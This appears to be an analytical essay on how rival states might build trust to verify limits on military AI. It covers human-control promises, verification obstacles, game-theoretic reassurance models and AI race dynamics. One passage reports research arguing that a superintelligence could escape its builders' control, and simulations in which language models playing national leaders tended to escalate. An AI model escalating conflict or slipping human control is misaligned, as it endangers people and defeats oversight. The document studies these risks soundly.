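# Sources of trust between states for verifying limits on military and security AI

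## What verification of military AI asks of states, and what trust means here

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification as the processes or tools that give one party greater confidence in another's compliance, typically by detecting violations. States have verified limits on missiles and chemical weapons for decades, but they have no comparable arrangement for military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). Without one, they may not accept limits at all. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a state that cannot trust others to hold back may refuse to do so itself, because it could end up at a strategic disadvantage if it alone held back.

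Some scholars and officials think such trust could come from interests, some from shared values, and others from institutions and regular communication. Another view is that good enough verification makes trust largely unnecessary.

Suppose two rival states promise each other that no AI system will launch a major strike without a human decision. This is a promise of human control, meaning that a person and not an AI system takes certain specified military decisions. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an understanding of this kind between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. To believe such a promise, each side would need to see much more than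 an officer at a console.

Before states could verify a promise of human control, they would have to agree on what it means. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* cites a 2012 US Defense Department definition, under which a person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot engage a target until an operator has selected and authorised it. A person "on the loop" can only step in to stop an action that the machine would otherwise carry out. A government whose officers were merely on the loop could make the technically true claim that humans were involved. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have all affirmed human control over nuclear weapons in some form, but as of July 2026 they had no agreed definitions and were not discussing among themselves how to put the principle into practice.

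AI may also have shaped a decision before a person makes it, by filtering the sensor data, ranking the threats and drafting the options that the decision-maker sees. Participants in a Federation of American Scientists workshop were fairly relaxed about AI in logistics and predictive maintenance (FAS, 2025). They worried about any role near the nuclear decision itself, from launch authority down to decision support and real-time analysis, especially where a person has no time to check the output. Saltini and Pan (2024) similarly argue in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that AI errors can spread through nuclear command systems even when a human makes the final decision.

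Human operators must also be able to reject what a military AI system tells them. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles, one after another. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, whose job was to pass such warnings up the chain, disbelieved the computer and declared a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, retell the episode and ask whether military AI systems can permit this kind of disobedience. Reports from Gaza suggest that human involvement can be minimal. Some operators of AI targeting tools there apparently spent about 20 seconds on each target, often only to confirm that the person was male. However, Israel has not disclosed its procedures, and Marijan (2025), in *Trust by Design?*, cautions that nobody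 can tell how typical these accounts are.

Each rival would have to see information ranging from source code and system diagrams to how many minutes an officer gets to think. This is some of the information armed forces guard most closely. Arms control scholars describe a transparency-security trade-off, in which the access that would prove compliance may also expose secrets or weaknesses. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) takes the point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the inspecting side could exploit what it learns in an arms race or a war. The trade-off exists for every weapon, but it is probably worst in nuclear command, where knowing how the other side decides to fire would greatly help anyone planning to fire first.

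### Why software leaves less to inspect than missiles

Inspectors can at least measure missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the two looked identical from outside. The missiles' warheads differed, so experts developed a detector that told them apart by their neutron emissions. Any trained inspector could check the reading against an objective standard.

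States gather this kind of evidence in two main ways. The first is national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, used to observe the other side from outside. The US-Soviet SALT agreements on strategic weapons relied on them. The second is on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors enter the other state's facilities.

Neither works well for software. Lamberth and Scharre observe that a "smart" weapon may look just like a "dumb" one, and that an autonomous vehicle's algorithm is hidden even when its sensors are visible. They think states could agree on rules for outward behaviour, such as how an uncrewed ship should act near other vessels. But an adversary would have little to observe if the limit concerned AI in nuclear command and control, where the promise about major strikes matters most.

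Even if inspectors get in and find a system that waits for a human order, the host can change the software after they leave, far more quickly than it could build another missile. Devices that monitor the code continuously might solve this problem, but they also create a risk. Lamberth and Scharre imagine a state that improves its software just before a conflict, sets off the alarm and so appears to have broken the agreement.

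Copying makes verification harder still. Inspectors who watch a crew cut up a missile know that the missile is gone, but a deleted AI model may survive on other drives. Trained models can also spread beyond their developers' control. Meta's language model LLaMA leaked onto an internet forum despite the company's attempts to limit access, and open versions comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared within 14 months of the original. Using a trained model generally takes much less computing power than training it, so a state could run a forbidden copy on modest equipment.

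The last difficulty is that soldiers and civilians use the same models and chips. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe describe military technologies along two dimensions: how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and how deeply the technology is embedded in armed forces and the civilian economy. The harder the uses are to tell apart, the more monitoring states need to catch violations. An essay in War on the Rocks applies the idea to biotechnology. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may hold commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing verification system, partly for this reason and partly because of political disputes. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder to verify, because software is intangible and changes fast.

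Hardware is a partial exception. A training cluster of thousands of advanced chips is a physical object. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of an expert workshop, explains that efforts to detect misuse have concentrated on hardware because software spreads easily and evades monitoring. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements rely on chips for the same reason. Counting chips could support a limit on how large a model a state may train. It would do very little to verify a promise of human control, because the same chips can run a system that waits for a person and a system that does not. Inspectors also cannot yet tell which kind of system they are looking at by examining the model's internals. Fujimoto and Benz judge that research that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into parts a human can understand has not produced evidence that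 experts everywhere would accept as conclusive.

Governments have so far relied on tools that are less demanding than verification. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps, such as hotlines or advance notice of exercises, that reduce secrecy and misunderstanding without limiting any weapon. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classifies the recent US-Chinese plans for an AI dialogue and an incident channel as confidence-building measures because they include no verification or enforcement. Another such tool is Track 2 dialogue, regular talks between unofficial experts from rival states, who can explore ideas their governments are not ready to commit to.

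### What "trust" refers to

The word "trust" has several meanings in debates about AI. *Can U.S. and China Rebuild Trust on AI?* (Xiao, 2025) lists trust in machines, in human-machine collaboration, in the users of AI systems, in institutions and between nations. Explaining why states accept limits and inspections requires distinguishing three of these meanings.

Trust can mean a belief about another state's aims. Xiao gives the usual definition in international relations, a positive expectation about another party's intentions, commitments and actions. For agreements, a narrower definition is more useful, in which trust is the probability a state assigns to another state preferring to keep an agreement rather than exploit it. Trust in this sense doesn't depend on liking the other state, and how much of it a state needs depends on what it stands to lose if it is wrong. A government might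 sign a pact on reporting AI accidents with a rival it thinks only fairly likely to comply, but demand near certainty before it scraps a weapon.

Relying on a checking system is different from trusting a rival's intentions. A government may be convinced that its rival would cheat if it could, and still sign an agreement because it expects to catch the cheating in time. It then relies on satellites, seals and instruments, and on the competence and impartiality of the people who run them. These can work or fail whatever the rival intends.

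The third kind of trust is confidence in an AI system itself, which Marijan calls "system trust" and separates from trust between states. Wang and Liu, in *How is “Trust” Between Humans and Machines Possible?*, doubt that it deserves the name, since in their view it amounts to reliance on expected performance, which can easily turn into a false sense of security. Whether a targeting model works as advertised is largely a question for engineers and commanders. It affects agreements between states only through the other two kinds of trust, which it can seriously damage. A government might be sure that its rival intends to keep humans in charge and still fear that the rival's software will mislead them. Fujimoto and Benz cite 2024 simulations by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models, playing national decision-makers, all tended to escalate. Those models are now old, but Fujimoto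 and Benz draw a more lasting worry from such work: if a military AI system causes an accident and its owner can neither explain the failure nor promise that it will not recur, the other side has less reason to believe anything the owner says about its intentions.

### Han Na's three kinds of trust

Han Na, an associate professor at the People's Public Security University of China, briefly sets out the division of trust into interests, values and institutions in a July 2024 China Daily article, *China promotes coordination of AI governance*. Han (2024) argues that the governance of AI security should start from trust between states, and distinguishes rational, value and environmental trust.

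Rational trust arises when each party decides whether to trust mainly by considering its own interests and strategies. Han treats it as the fundamental consideration and the prerequisite for the other two. (The English text prints "national trust" in this definition, apparently by mistake, since the previous sentence and the article's closing argument both use "rational trust".) Value trust rests on emotional, cultural and cognitive concepts, and serves as a guiding philosophy and key condition. Environmental trust rests on communication mechanisms and governance systems, which supply the channels and safeguards. Plainer names for the three would be interest-based, value-based, and institutional or communicative trust.

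Han proposes a programme of common technical standards and ethical norms, risk assessment, and a governance system within the framework of the United Nations, and blames Western alliances for some of the obstacles. The article does not test this programme on any pair of states that came to trust each other, and it does not discuss verification. It also leaves the order of events unclear. Han first calls rational trust the prerequisite, but later says that value trust, environmental trust and cooperation will gradually enhance it. Both can be true, because a little trust could make possible the cooperation that produces more. Marijan says much the same when she calls trust both an input and an output of successful governance. But Han does not explain how much trust two rivals need before they can begin, or what they should do if they have none.

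Western scholars of international relations usually divide the subject differently. *Trust in International Relations* (Haukkala, van de Wetering and Vuorelma, 2018) adopts Jan Ruzicka and Vincent Keating's division of trust into rational calculation, social relation and psychological state. In the rational account, a state takes a calculated risk by giving another state some power over its interests, because it predicts that the other will find it worthwhile to reciprocate. In the social account, which the book illustrates with Aaron Hoffman's work, a state expects others to do what is right, and shared rules and identities support that expectation. The psychological account concerns emotions and temperament. Brian Rathbun, for instance, argues that some leaders are more inclined to trust than others and are therefore readier to commit their countries to binding treaties.

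*百年大变局下全球信任赤字治理的现实挑战与中国路径* (Dai and Jiang, 2022), a Chinese article on the global "trust deficit" and China's answer to it, divides trust into rational, emotional and moral kinds. In their scheme, rational trust is a means of getting the greatest return. Emotional trust grows out of accumulated rational trust and similar history, culture and values. Moral trust rests on justice and the common development of humanity. Dai and Jiang present moral trust partly as an ideal that Western states obstruct, so the category is a political argument as well as a description.

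These schemes sort by different criteria. Ruzicka and Keating sort theories by their conception of trust, and the same treaty can have a rational, a social and a psychological explanation. Dai and Jiang sort by a state's grounds for choosing to trust. Han seems to do so only in part. Interests and shared values are grounds for believing something about another state, whereas a hotline or an international agency is mostly a way to give a government such grounds or to change the consequences of cheating.

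Accounts of trust classify institutions differently. Han gives them their own category. Dai and Jiang place trust in institutions under rational trust, alongside trust based on interests and on power. In the social account, rules help constitute the trusting relationship itself. Two researchers could therefore agree on every fact about how an inspection agency won over a suspicious government and still classify the case under different kinds of trust. Han's categories are still a convenient way to group the arguments, but putting a case in a category does not explain it.

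### The security dilemma and the problem of telling rivals apart

None of these divisions gives a state a way to find out what its rival wants. This difficulty is known as the security dilemma. States that want only safety arm against each other because neither can be sure of the other's aims. For example, one country might automate part of its missile defence because it fears a surprise attack. Its neighbour, which has no plans to attack, cannot tell whether the new system is for defence or for a first strike, so it speeds up its own forces in response. The first country then has more reason to be afraid. According to Haukkala and colleagues, realist scholars long treated the lack of trust between states as so self-evident that they hardly studied it.

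Models of trust simplify states' aims by assuming two types of state. A security-seeking state prefers mutual cooperation to cheating. It will keep an agreement if it expects the other side to do so, although it may still break one out of fear. A greedy state prefers to cheat while the other complies. Two security-seeking states that arm against each other would both have been better off knowing each other's type, but a state facing a greedy rival is right to be suspicious. Trust, in the narrow sense given above, is the probability a state assigns to its rival being security-seeking.

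Talking does not easily raise that probability, because a greedy state also gains from sounding peaceful. A bare promise to keep humans in charge of AI is close to cheap talk, meaning a statement that a state can make without sacrifice whether or not it is true. The promise may be sincere, and it may help two governments that already want the same thing to settle on a common rule, but it does little to show which type of state made it. Many confidence-building measures have the same weakness. Marijan describes them as a way of signalling good faith through deeds, but a greedy state would give up almost nothing by publishing a national AI strategy, one of the early steps she suggests.

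A costly signal is an act that reveals something about a state's aims because a greedy state would lose too much by imitating it. The act has to hurt a greedy state more than a security-seeking one. A parade is expensive, but it does not meet this test because either type of state can hold one. Dismantling an automated launch system would meet it if the greedy state had meant to use the system. Admitting inspectors can also work, since a state that intends to cheat has more to fear from them. A refusal to admit them is much harder to interpret. A greedy state refuses because inspectors would find its cheating, but a security-seeking state may also refuse because inspectors would learn about its weaknesses, and a rival cannot easily tell which reason applies.

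## The view that trust follows from interests

On the interest-based view, a state trusts a promise when it can see that keeping it benefits the state that made it. A government can therefore trust a promise from a rival whose character it knows little about, if it has a fair idea of what the rival stands to gain or lose. The political scientist Andrew Kydd, in *International Relations Theory*, starts from the premise that states can agree only to things they want to do anyway or can enforce on each other by threatening punishment. If he is right, an agreement on military AI will last only if neither side has reason to leave it.

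Enemies can have this kind of trust, and negotiators can help create it. They can adjust the terms of a deal until compliance benefits both sides, whereas they can do very little about the other side's culture or ideology. *A 'New Yalta' for AI Governance?* (Sheng, 2025) recommends this approach to the United States and China. The two would hold a "transactional" dialogue, identify what each wants (such as economic revitalisation or political achievements), and trade in small steps without waiting until they trust each other.

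The view assumes that governments act on their judgement of consequences. Kydd calls that assumption clearly false as a description, though perhaps close enough to the truth in some settings. A more practical difficulty is that a rival's interests are partly hidden.

### Kydd's two-round game

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, uses a game to study how two states in this position could reassure each other. Each state knows whether it is security-seeking or greedy but can only guess the other's type. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give payoffs for a version of this game. Both states choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or cheat, and their payoffs are:

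| Outcome | Security-seeking state gets | Greedy state gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It cheats, the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both cheat | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates, the other cheats | −1 | −1 |

Being cheated hurts both types of state equally. They differ only in what they gain from a cooperative partner. If they play only once, the greedy state always cheats.

The security-seeking state's choice depends on its trust in the other, *t*. If it cooperates, it gets 2 with probability *t* and −1 otherwise, which averages 3*t* − 1. If it cheats, it gets 1 with probability *t* and 0 otherwise, which averages *t*. Cooperating is at least as good as cheating only if 3*t* − 1 is at least *t*, so trust must be at least 1/2. Two peaceful states that give each other a one-in-five chance of being peaceful will therefore both cheat, and each will get 0 instead of the 2 it would have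 got if both had cooperated.

Kydd's remedy is to play a smaller round first, with the payoffs in the table multiplied by a number *a*, usually a fraction. Each state then sees what the other did, revises its beliefs and plays the full-sized round. Suppose that security-seeking states cooperate in the small round and greedy states cheat. Each state then knows the other's type, two security-seeking states can safely cooperate in the full-sized round, and any state that cheated earlier gets nothing more. This arrangement lasts only if neither type would do better by behaving like the other.

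A greedy state could imitate a security-seeking one. It would then get exactly *a* less in the first round, whichever type it meets. Against a security-seeking state it gets *a* instead of 2*a*, and against another greedy state it gets −*a* instead of 0. In return, it has a chance *t* of having fooled a security-seeking partner, which it can cheat in the second round for a gain of 2. The expected gain from cheating is 2*t*, so imitation leaves the greedy state no better off if *a* is at least 2*t*.

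A security-seeking state loses less on average by making the same gesture. Cooperating in the first round gains it *a* against another security-seeking state (2*a* instead of *a*) and loses it *a* against a greedy one. Its average loss is (1 − *t*)*a* − *ta*, or (1 − 2*t*)*a*. Its possible gain from mutual cooperation in the second round is also worth 2*t* on average. When trust is below 1/2, it will take the risk if *a* is no more than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

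Cooperation in the first round therefore separates the two types when *a* lies between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

| Trust (*t*) | Smallest first-round stakes that work | Largest first-round stakes that work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 |

With trust at 0.2 and a first round half the size of the second, for example, a security-seeking state averages 0.2 by cooperating in the first round and 0.1 by cheating. A greedy state averages 0.1 by cooperating and 0.2 by cheating. If the first round is too small, greedy states cooperate in it at least some of the time so they can gain more by cheating later. If it is too large, even security-seeking states will not risk cooperating.

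At any level of trust above zero, there are some stakes at which states can still cooperate. Kydd concluded in a 2005 book, quoted by Yoder and Haynes, that security-seeking states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". His result is a serious problem for offensive realists, who hold that states can almost never be confident of each other's aims and must assume the worst.

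But the game shows only that reassurance is possible. If each state expects the other to cheat in both rounds, cheating in both rounds is also stable, though Kydd sets this outcome aside as unrealistic. People may also be more cautious than the model's states, since students who played the game for money cooperated much less often than it predicted. Even when the first round works as intended, a peaceful government that makes the opening gesture with trust at 0.2 has a four-in-five chance of being cheated, and it would have to defend that risk at home.

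### Choosing a first AI agreement

Suppose that two rivals want a ban on AI systems launching major strikes, and each thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the other is security-seeking. Their first agreement would have to matter between 40 and 67 per cent as much as the ban. A shared glossary or a hotline falls far below that. Dismantling an automated launch system in the first round might be too risky for a peaceful state that still expects the worst of its rival. A better first agreement would fall in between, perhaps a joint suspension of one class of autonomous weapon that both armed forces want to have. A state that cheated would then gain a real advantage, but one that its rival could survive.

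Rivals with less trust need a smaller first step and must also choose its size more precisely. The gap between the two bounds is 4*t*²/(1 − 2*t*), so at low trust it shrinks roughly with the square of *t*. When trust falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the gap narrows from 0.27 to 0.01. No defence ministry can estimate the value of an agreement that precisely, especially when it must also guess how its rival values it. Kydd's guarantee therefore holds mathematically at very low trust but would be of little use to negotiators.

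The game also assumes that, before the second round begins, each side sees whether the other cooperated in the first. This favours starting with an agreement about outward behaviour rather than one about software.

The term "costly signal" may not fit the first round. The information comes from the state's decision to cooperate, while the stakes are a feature of the situation. Cooperating is a gamble, but it may not be costly, because a security-seeking state ends the round better off than if it had cheated, provided its partner reciprocates.

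Kydd could reply that a signal has to be costly only to a state that would send it dishonestly, a point that Yoder (2026) makes about credible signals in general in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*. In the game, the greedy state loses the full *a* every time it imitates. Kydd's central result is also about risk. He finds that reassurance works if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. This reply seems to answer the objection to the word "costly". The objection does, however, highlight that the game leaves out who sets the stakes. In real negotiations, a greedy state would press for a first agreement small enough to imitate. A frightened but peaceful state might ask for the same thing, so the request would reveal little about which kind of state made it.

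A more serious limit, according to Yoder, is that a hostile state that expects to grow stronger has good reason to behave well while it is weak, since early misbehaviour could provoke others into holding it back. When China cooperated with US-led institutions in the early 2000s, American observers could not tell whether it accepted those institutions or was waiting for more power, because it would probably have cooperated in either case.

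Suppose a greedy state expects to be strong enough by the second round to gain 4 by cheating instead of 2. It then gains by imitating a peaceful state in the first round whenever *a* is below 4*t*. With trust at 0.2, the first round would need stakes of at least 0.8 to deter imitation, but a peaceful state will risk no more than 0.67, so no first agreement can separate the two types. Rapid progress in AI makes such expectations more likely, because a state may believe that a few more years of development will give it a large military lead.

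Peaceful states may also have reasons to refuse a first step. Yoder points out that most known ways of reassuring a rival, such as cutting forces or forgoing an efficient offensive weapon, can leave a state vulnerable to third parties. In Kydd's game, this vulnerability would lower the maximum stakes that a security-seeking state accepts.

### A race that endangers both racers

Kydd assumes the payoffs in his game, and how much hope the interest-based view offers for AI depends on the real payoffs. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the most extreme case, a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that two assumptions behind calls for such a race actually make racing a terrible idea. The assumptions, which they accept for the sake of argument, are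 that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

Their first reason is the risk of war. Superintelligence would be decisive only if it could defeat an opponent's nuclear deterrent. A nuclear-armed rival that saw such a system coming would have reason to attack the data centres and chip plants before it was finished. Better security would not remove this danger, because a rival that could no longer steal the technology to keep pace and erase the advantage would be more tempted to use force.

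The winner might then lose control of its own system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that a decisive advantage makes it both worse and more likely. It is worse because a system that can overwhelm every army can also overwhelm the state that built it. It is more likely because the system's abilities would probably have to grow very fast to gain such a lead, leaving engineers little time to develop methods of control. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have enormous power over their own country, and a democracy that had raced to protect itself might not survive.

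If both governments accept this reasoning, each would prefer that neither built superintelligence, and each would race only if it feared the other would. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but may each leave to chase a hare if they doubt the others will stay. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table fits their argument only if the column player's payoff comes first.) Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back then yields 10*p* on average and racing yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* exceeds 1/9.

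Kydd's single-round game requires a probability of at least 1/2. The requirement is much lower here because mutual restraint is worth much more than anything a race could bring. Katzke and Futerman conclude that even imperfect verification could be enough to start cooperation.

The figure of 1/9 comes from invented payoffs rather than an estimate, and another example in the same paper points the other way. In that example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead, which it regards as just as disastrous as losing control, whatever the result. It builds because a 10 per cent risk is better than a 20 per cent risk. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. Counting the dangers of war and domestic upheaval among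 the risks of racing lowers that threshold. If racing carried a total risk of 30 per cent, 70 per cent confidence would be enough. The dispute about trust is therefore partly about how dangerous the technology is.

Katzke and Futerman's argument also changes what a state must trust its rival about. In Kydd's game, a state worries that its rival may be greedy. Katzke and Futerman argue that no rational and informed state would want to race alone, so the remaining doubt is whether the rival understands the danger and believes that others understand it too.

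### When one side expects to win

Many supporters of racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field, instead see a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the supporters' reasoning in *Against racing to AGI* before arguing against it. They reason that if AGI is feasible soon and lets its owner dominate everyone else, then racing alone is better than mutual restraint, and falling behind is the worst outcome.

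Trust does not help in a prisoner's dilemma, because each state would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. A rival that sees this is right to distrust it. A race can also start when only one side prefers racing. A government that expects a decisive advantage is the greedy type in Kydd's sense, and a peaceful rival that recognises this should race too. The interest-based view can therefore explain distrust as easily as trust.

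Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the payoff of a mutual race, because haste raises the risk of catastrophe. They then lower the payoff of racing alone, because the leader may be unable to gain a decisive advantage. It might need to be far ahead to do so, and competitors can steal its models or sabotage its data centres.

| Version of the race | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Confidence needed to hold back |
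|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing, in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reconstruction | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| The same after both revisions | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Certainty |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | More than 1/9 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution that only the order of their numbers matters. Even so, the second row is less encouraging than they suggest. Racing alone now only ties with mutual restraint, so they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But a state with the slightest doubt about its rival would still do better to race, since it loses nothing if the rival holds back and is protected if the rival races. Restraint becomes attractive only when mutual restraint is clearly better than winning alone.

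They then argue that deterrence and cooperation could create that margin and turn the game into a stag hunt. They discuss a deterrence proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's project to build superintelligence. A state that expects sabotage has less to gain from racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the threat could hold progress back permanently, because better algorithms and chips would eventually make large, vulnerable data centres unnecessary. The threat could also lead to military escalation.

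Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, set out when each reading applies. In their model, two states choose whether to race or pause. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, which would do each state *C* times as much harm as a safe win does good. The formulas in the paper's appendix give results for two evenly matched states that regard the contest as winner-takes-all and have little doubt that superintelligence is possible. Racing is the only stable outcome if *C* is below about 1.6. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a stag hunt, and trust decides the outcome. Above 8.9, each would pause whatever the other did. If winning brings only 70 per cent as much advantage over the loser, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

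An uneven contest is harder to stop. Suppose *C* is 2, which puts evenly matched rivals in a stag hunt, and one state then gains a lead that gives it a 73 per cent chance of winning if both make the same choice. Under the same formulas, the trailing state would race even if the leader paused, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. Because the trailing state's interests have changed, the leader can no longer trust it to pause and does better to race too, although it would have accepted a mutual pause.

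In practice, leaders act on these costs as they perceive them. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, citing warnings from scientists, American opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration by 28 countries and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. Sheng notes that Trump has rescinded the order, so it is now weak support. None of this evidence shows how leaders in Washington or Beijing weigh the danger against the value of winning.

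It is also unclear whether both governments are racing. A company's plan is not necessarily its government's, though opponents of a moratorium cite the roadmap to superintelligence announced by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, and backed by more than 53 billion dollars, as proof that China will not stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no real race to AGI was under way, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) maintains that only Washington so far appears to be promoting the idea of one. If so, talk of an inevitable race could do harm by giving Beijing grounds to think that the United States would exploit any restraint.

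Sheng describes Chinese-American relations on AI as a prisoner's dilemma, but his account of the problem fits a stag hunt at least as well. He writes that the two sides may recognise that cooperation would benefit both and still fail to cooperate because they distrust each other. His remedy of patient dialogue also makes more sense in a stag hunt, because talking would not change what either side wants to do in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

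Most military AI is not superintelligence, and Katzke and Futerman do not extend their optimism to it. They expect arms control for AI in general to fail because its military and civilian uses are so hard to separate, and they suggest covering systems such as autonomous drones in separate agreements. The interests at stake probably also differ between uses. Software that could start a nuclear war by mistake endangers its owner as much as its target, so a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches partly resembles a stag hunt. Faster targeting on a conventional battlefield may give an army an advantage without comparable danger to itself, so a rival would have good reason to doubt a promise of restraint.

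## The view that trust follows from shared values

Kydd's game takes the starting level of trust as given, so it does not explain why two states start at one in five rather than nine in ten. Supporters of the value-based view try to explain this. They think a government judges another state's intentions largely by that state's politics and culture, so it expects good faith from states that resemble its own and suspects others. Two peaceful states that start with enough trust can skip the smaller first round in Kydd's game.

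Nuclear weapons are the best example. Adler and Barnett (1998) point out in *A framework for the study of security communities* that democratic nuclear powers do not feel threatened by each other's arsenals. When France left NATO's integrated command in the 1960s and insisted on an independent nuclear force, its allies did not see that force as a threat to their survival. The same countries worried a great deal about the weapons Iraq and Iran might build. Someone who thinks trust follows from shared interests could answer that France had nothing to gain by attacking its allies, but a defender of the shared-values view would reply that this was partly because they shared values.

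### The democratic peace

The broadest evidence comes from research on war. Democracies have gone to war about as often as other states since 1816 but have almost never fought each other, according to Risse's review in *Democratic Peace*. They seem to treat each other differently from how they treat other states, since a general reluctance to fight would have meant fewer wars overall.

Maoz and Russett (1993), in *Normative and Structural Causes of Democratic Peace, 1946-1986*, tested the pattern on pairs of states that were neighbours or included a major power. They had 36,162 observations, one for each pair in each year. One data set recorded military disputes in 714 of these, and another in 448. Democracy made disputes less likely to break out and less likely to escalate, even after they accounted for wealth, economic growth, alliances, distance and relative strength.

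They then compared two explanations. The structural explanation is that democratic leaders need the support of legislatures and voters before they can fight, which takes time. The normative explanation is that democracies carry the habits of compromise they practise at home into foreign policy. Norms take years to develop, so if they matter, old democracies should clash less than new ones. If constraints matter, a democracy's age should make no difference, but coalition governments should be more cautious than single-party ones. Maoz and Russett found support for both explanations, with more consistent support for norms. This matters for trust because constraints alone might not produce it. Risse observes that a leader who knows a rival is constrained in this way could be tempted to strike first.

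Some scholars doubt the finding or its proposed cause. Christopher Layne examined four crises between democracies and argued that considerations of power, not liberal values, prevented war. Risse replies that in two of them, both between Britain and the United States, each side's view of the other as a liberal democracy strongly influenced the outcome. In a third, the Ruhr crisis of 1923, it is doubtful that the French saw unstable Weimar Germany as a liberal democracy. But this defence lets scholars explain away most contrary cases afterwards, because a state only has to look undemocratic to its rival to lose the benefit of the doubt. Mousseau (2009), in *The Social Market Roots of Democratic Peace*, traces the peace to economies in which people rely heavily on contracts, and advises powers with such economies to support economic opportunity abroad rather than promote democracy.

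Even if democracy causes peace between democracies, confidence that another state will not attack is different from confidence that it will keep an agreement. Two democracies may be certain that they will never fight each other and still suspect each other of evading a limit on AI.

### How similarity could produce trust

Open politics makes a state's promises easier to check. Democratic governments have to argue about foreign policy in public, and Risse thinks that the more of this debate outsiders see, the more easily they can satisfy themselves that the state has no aggressive plans. A democracy that secretly broke an AI agreement would have to hide the violation from journalists, courts, its own engineers and the legislators who approve the money, so its partners might learn of it without sending inspectors.

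Democratic openness is probably a weaker source of trust for military AI than for most policy. Van Buuren (2025), in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, argues that nuclear weapons policy evades democratic control even in democracies, and that a change of strategy can limit the problem but not remove it. *Why do states bother to deceive?* (2008) sets out to explain why democratic governments also try to deceive their own citizens about foreign policy. A ban on automated launch would apply to the most secret part of the state, where software can be changed without first winning a public debate. When a democracy signs an agreement with an autocracy, the autocracy can read its partner's newspapers and budgets, but the democracy gets much less information in return and so has more reason to demand inspections.

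Shared norms also reduce the number of acts whose meaning states can dispute. Risse describes norms as communication devices, because they give governments a common framework for explaining their actions. Suppose a treaty requires human judgement before every strike, and an officer approves thirty targets in ten minutes. Two armies that train their officers under the same legal rules would probably agree on whether the officer broke the treaty, while two armies with different rules could each sincerely accuse the other of cheating. After a violation, Risse expects democratic leaders to apologise, justify themselves or offer compensation, and a partner with the same norms can recognise what they are doing.

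A common identity affects how states interpret ambiguous acts. People tend to attribute others' behaviour to character and their own to circumstances, and Risse applies this finding from psychology to governments. If officials believe that democracies are peaceful by character, they have an innocent explanation ready when a fellow democracy does something odd. Risse quotes Michael Doyle's claim that "fellow liberals benefit from a presumption of amity", while non-liberal states suffer from a presumption of enmity.

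Some of this is just sound reasoning from different starting points. Suppose a state suddenly replaces the software in its early-warning system and refuses to say why, and a greedy state is twice as likely to do this as a security-seeking one. A government whose trust stood at 0.9 should lower it to about 0.82, and one whose trust stood at 0.2 should lower it to about 0.11. Both become more suspicious, but the first still has ample reason to cooperate.

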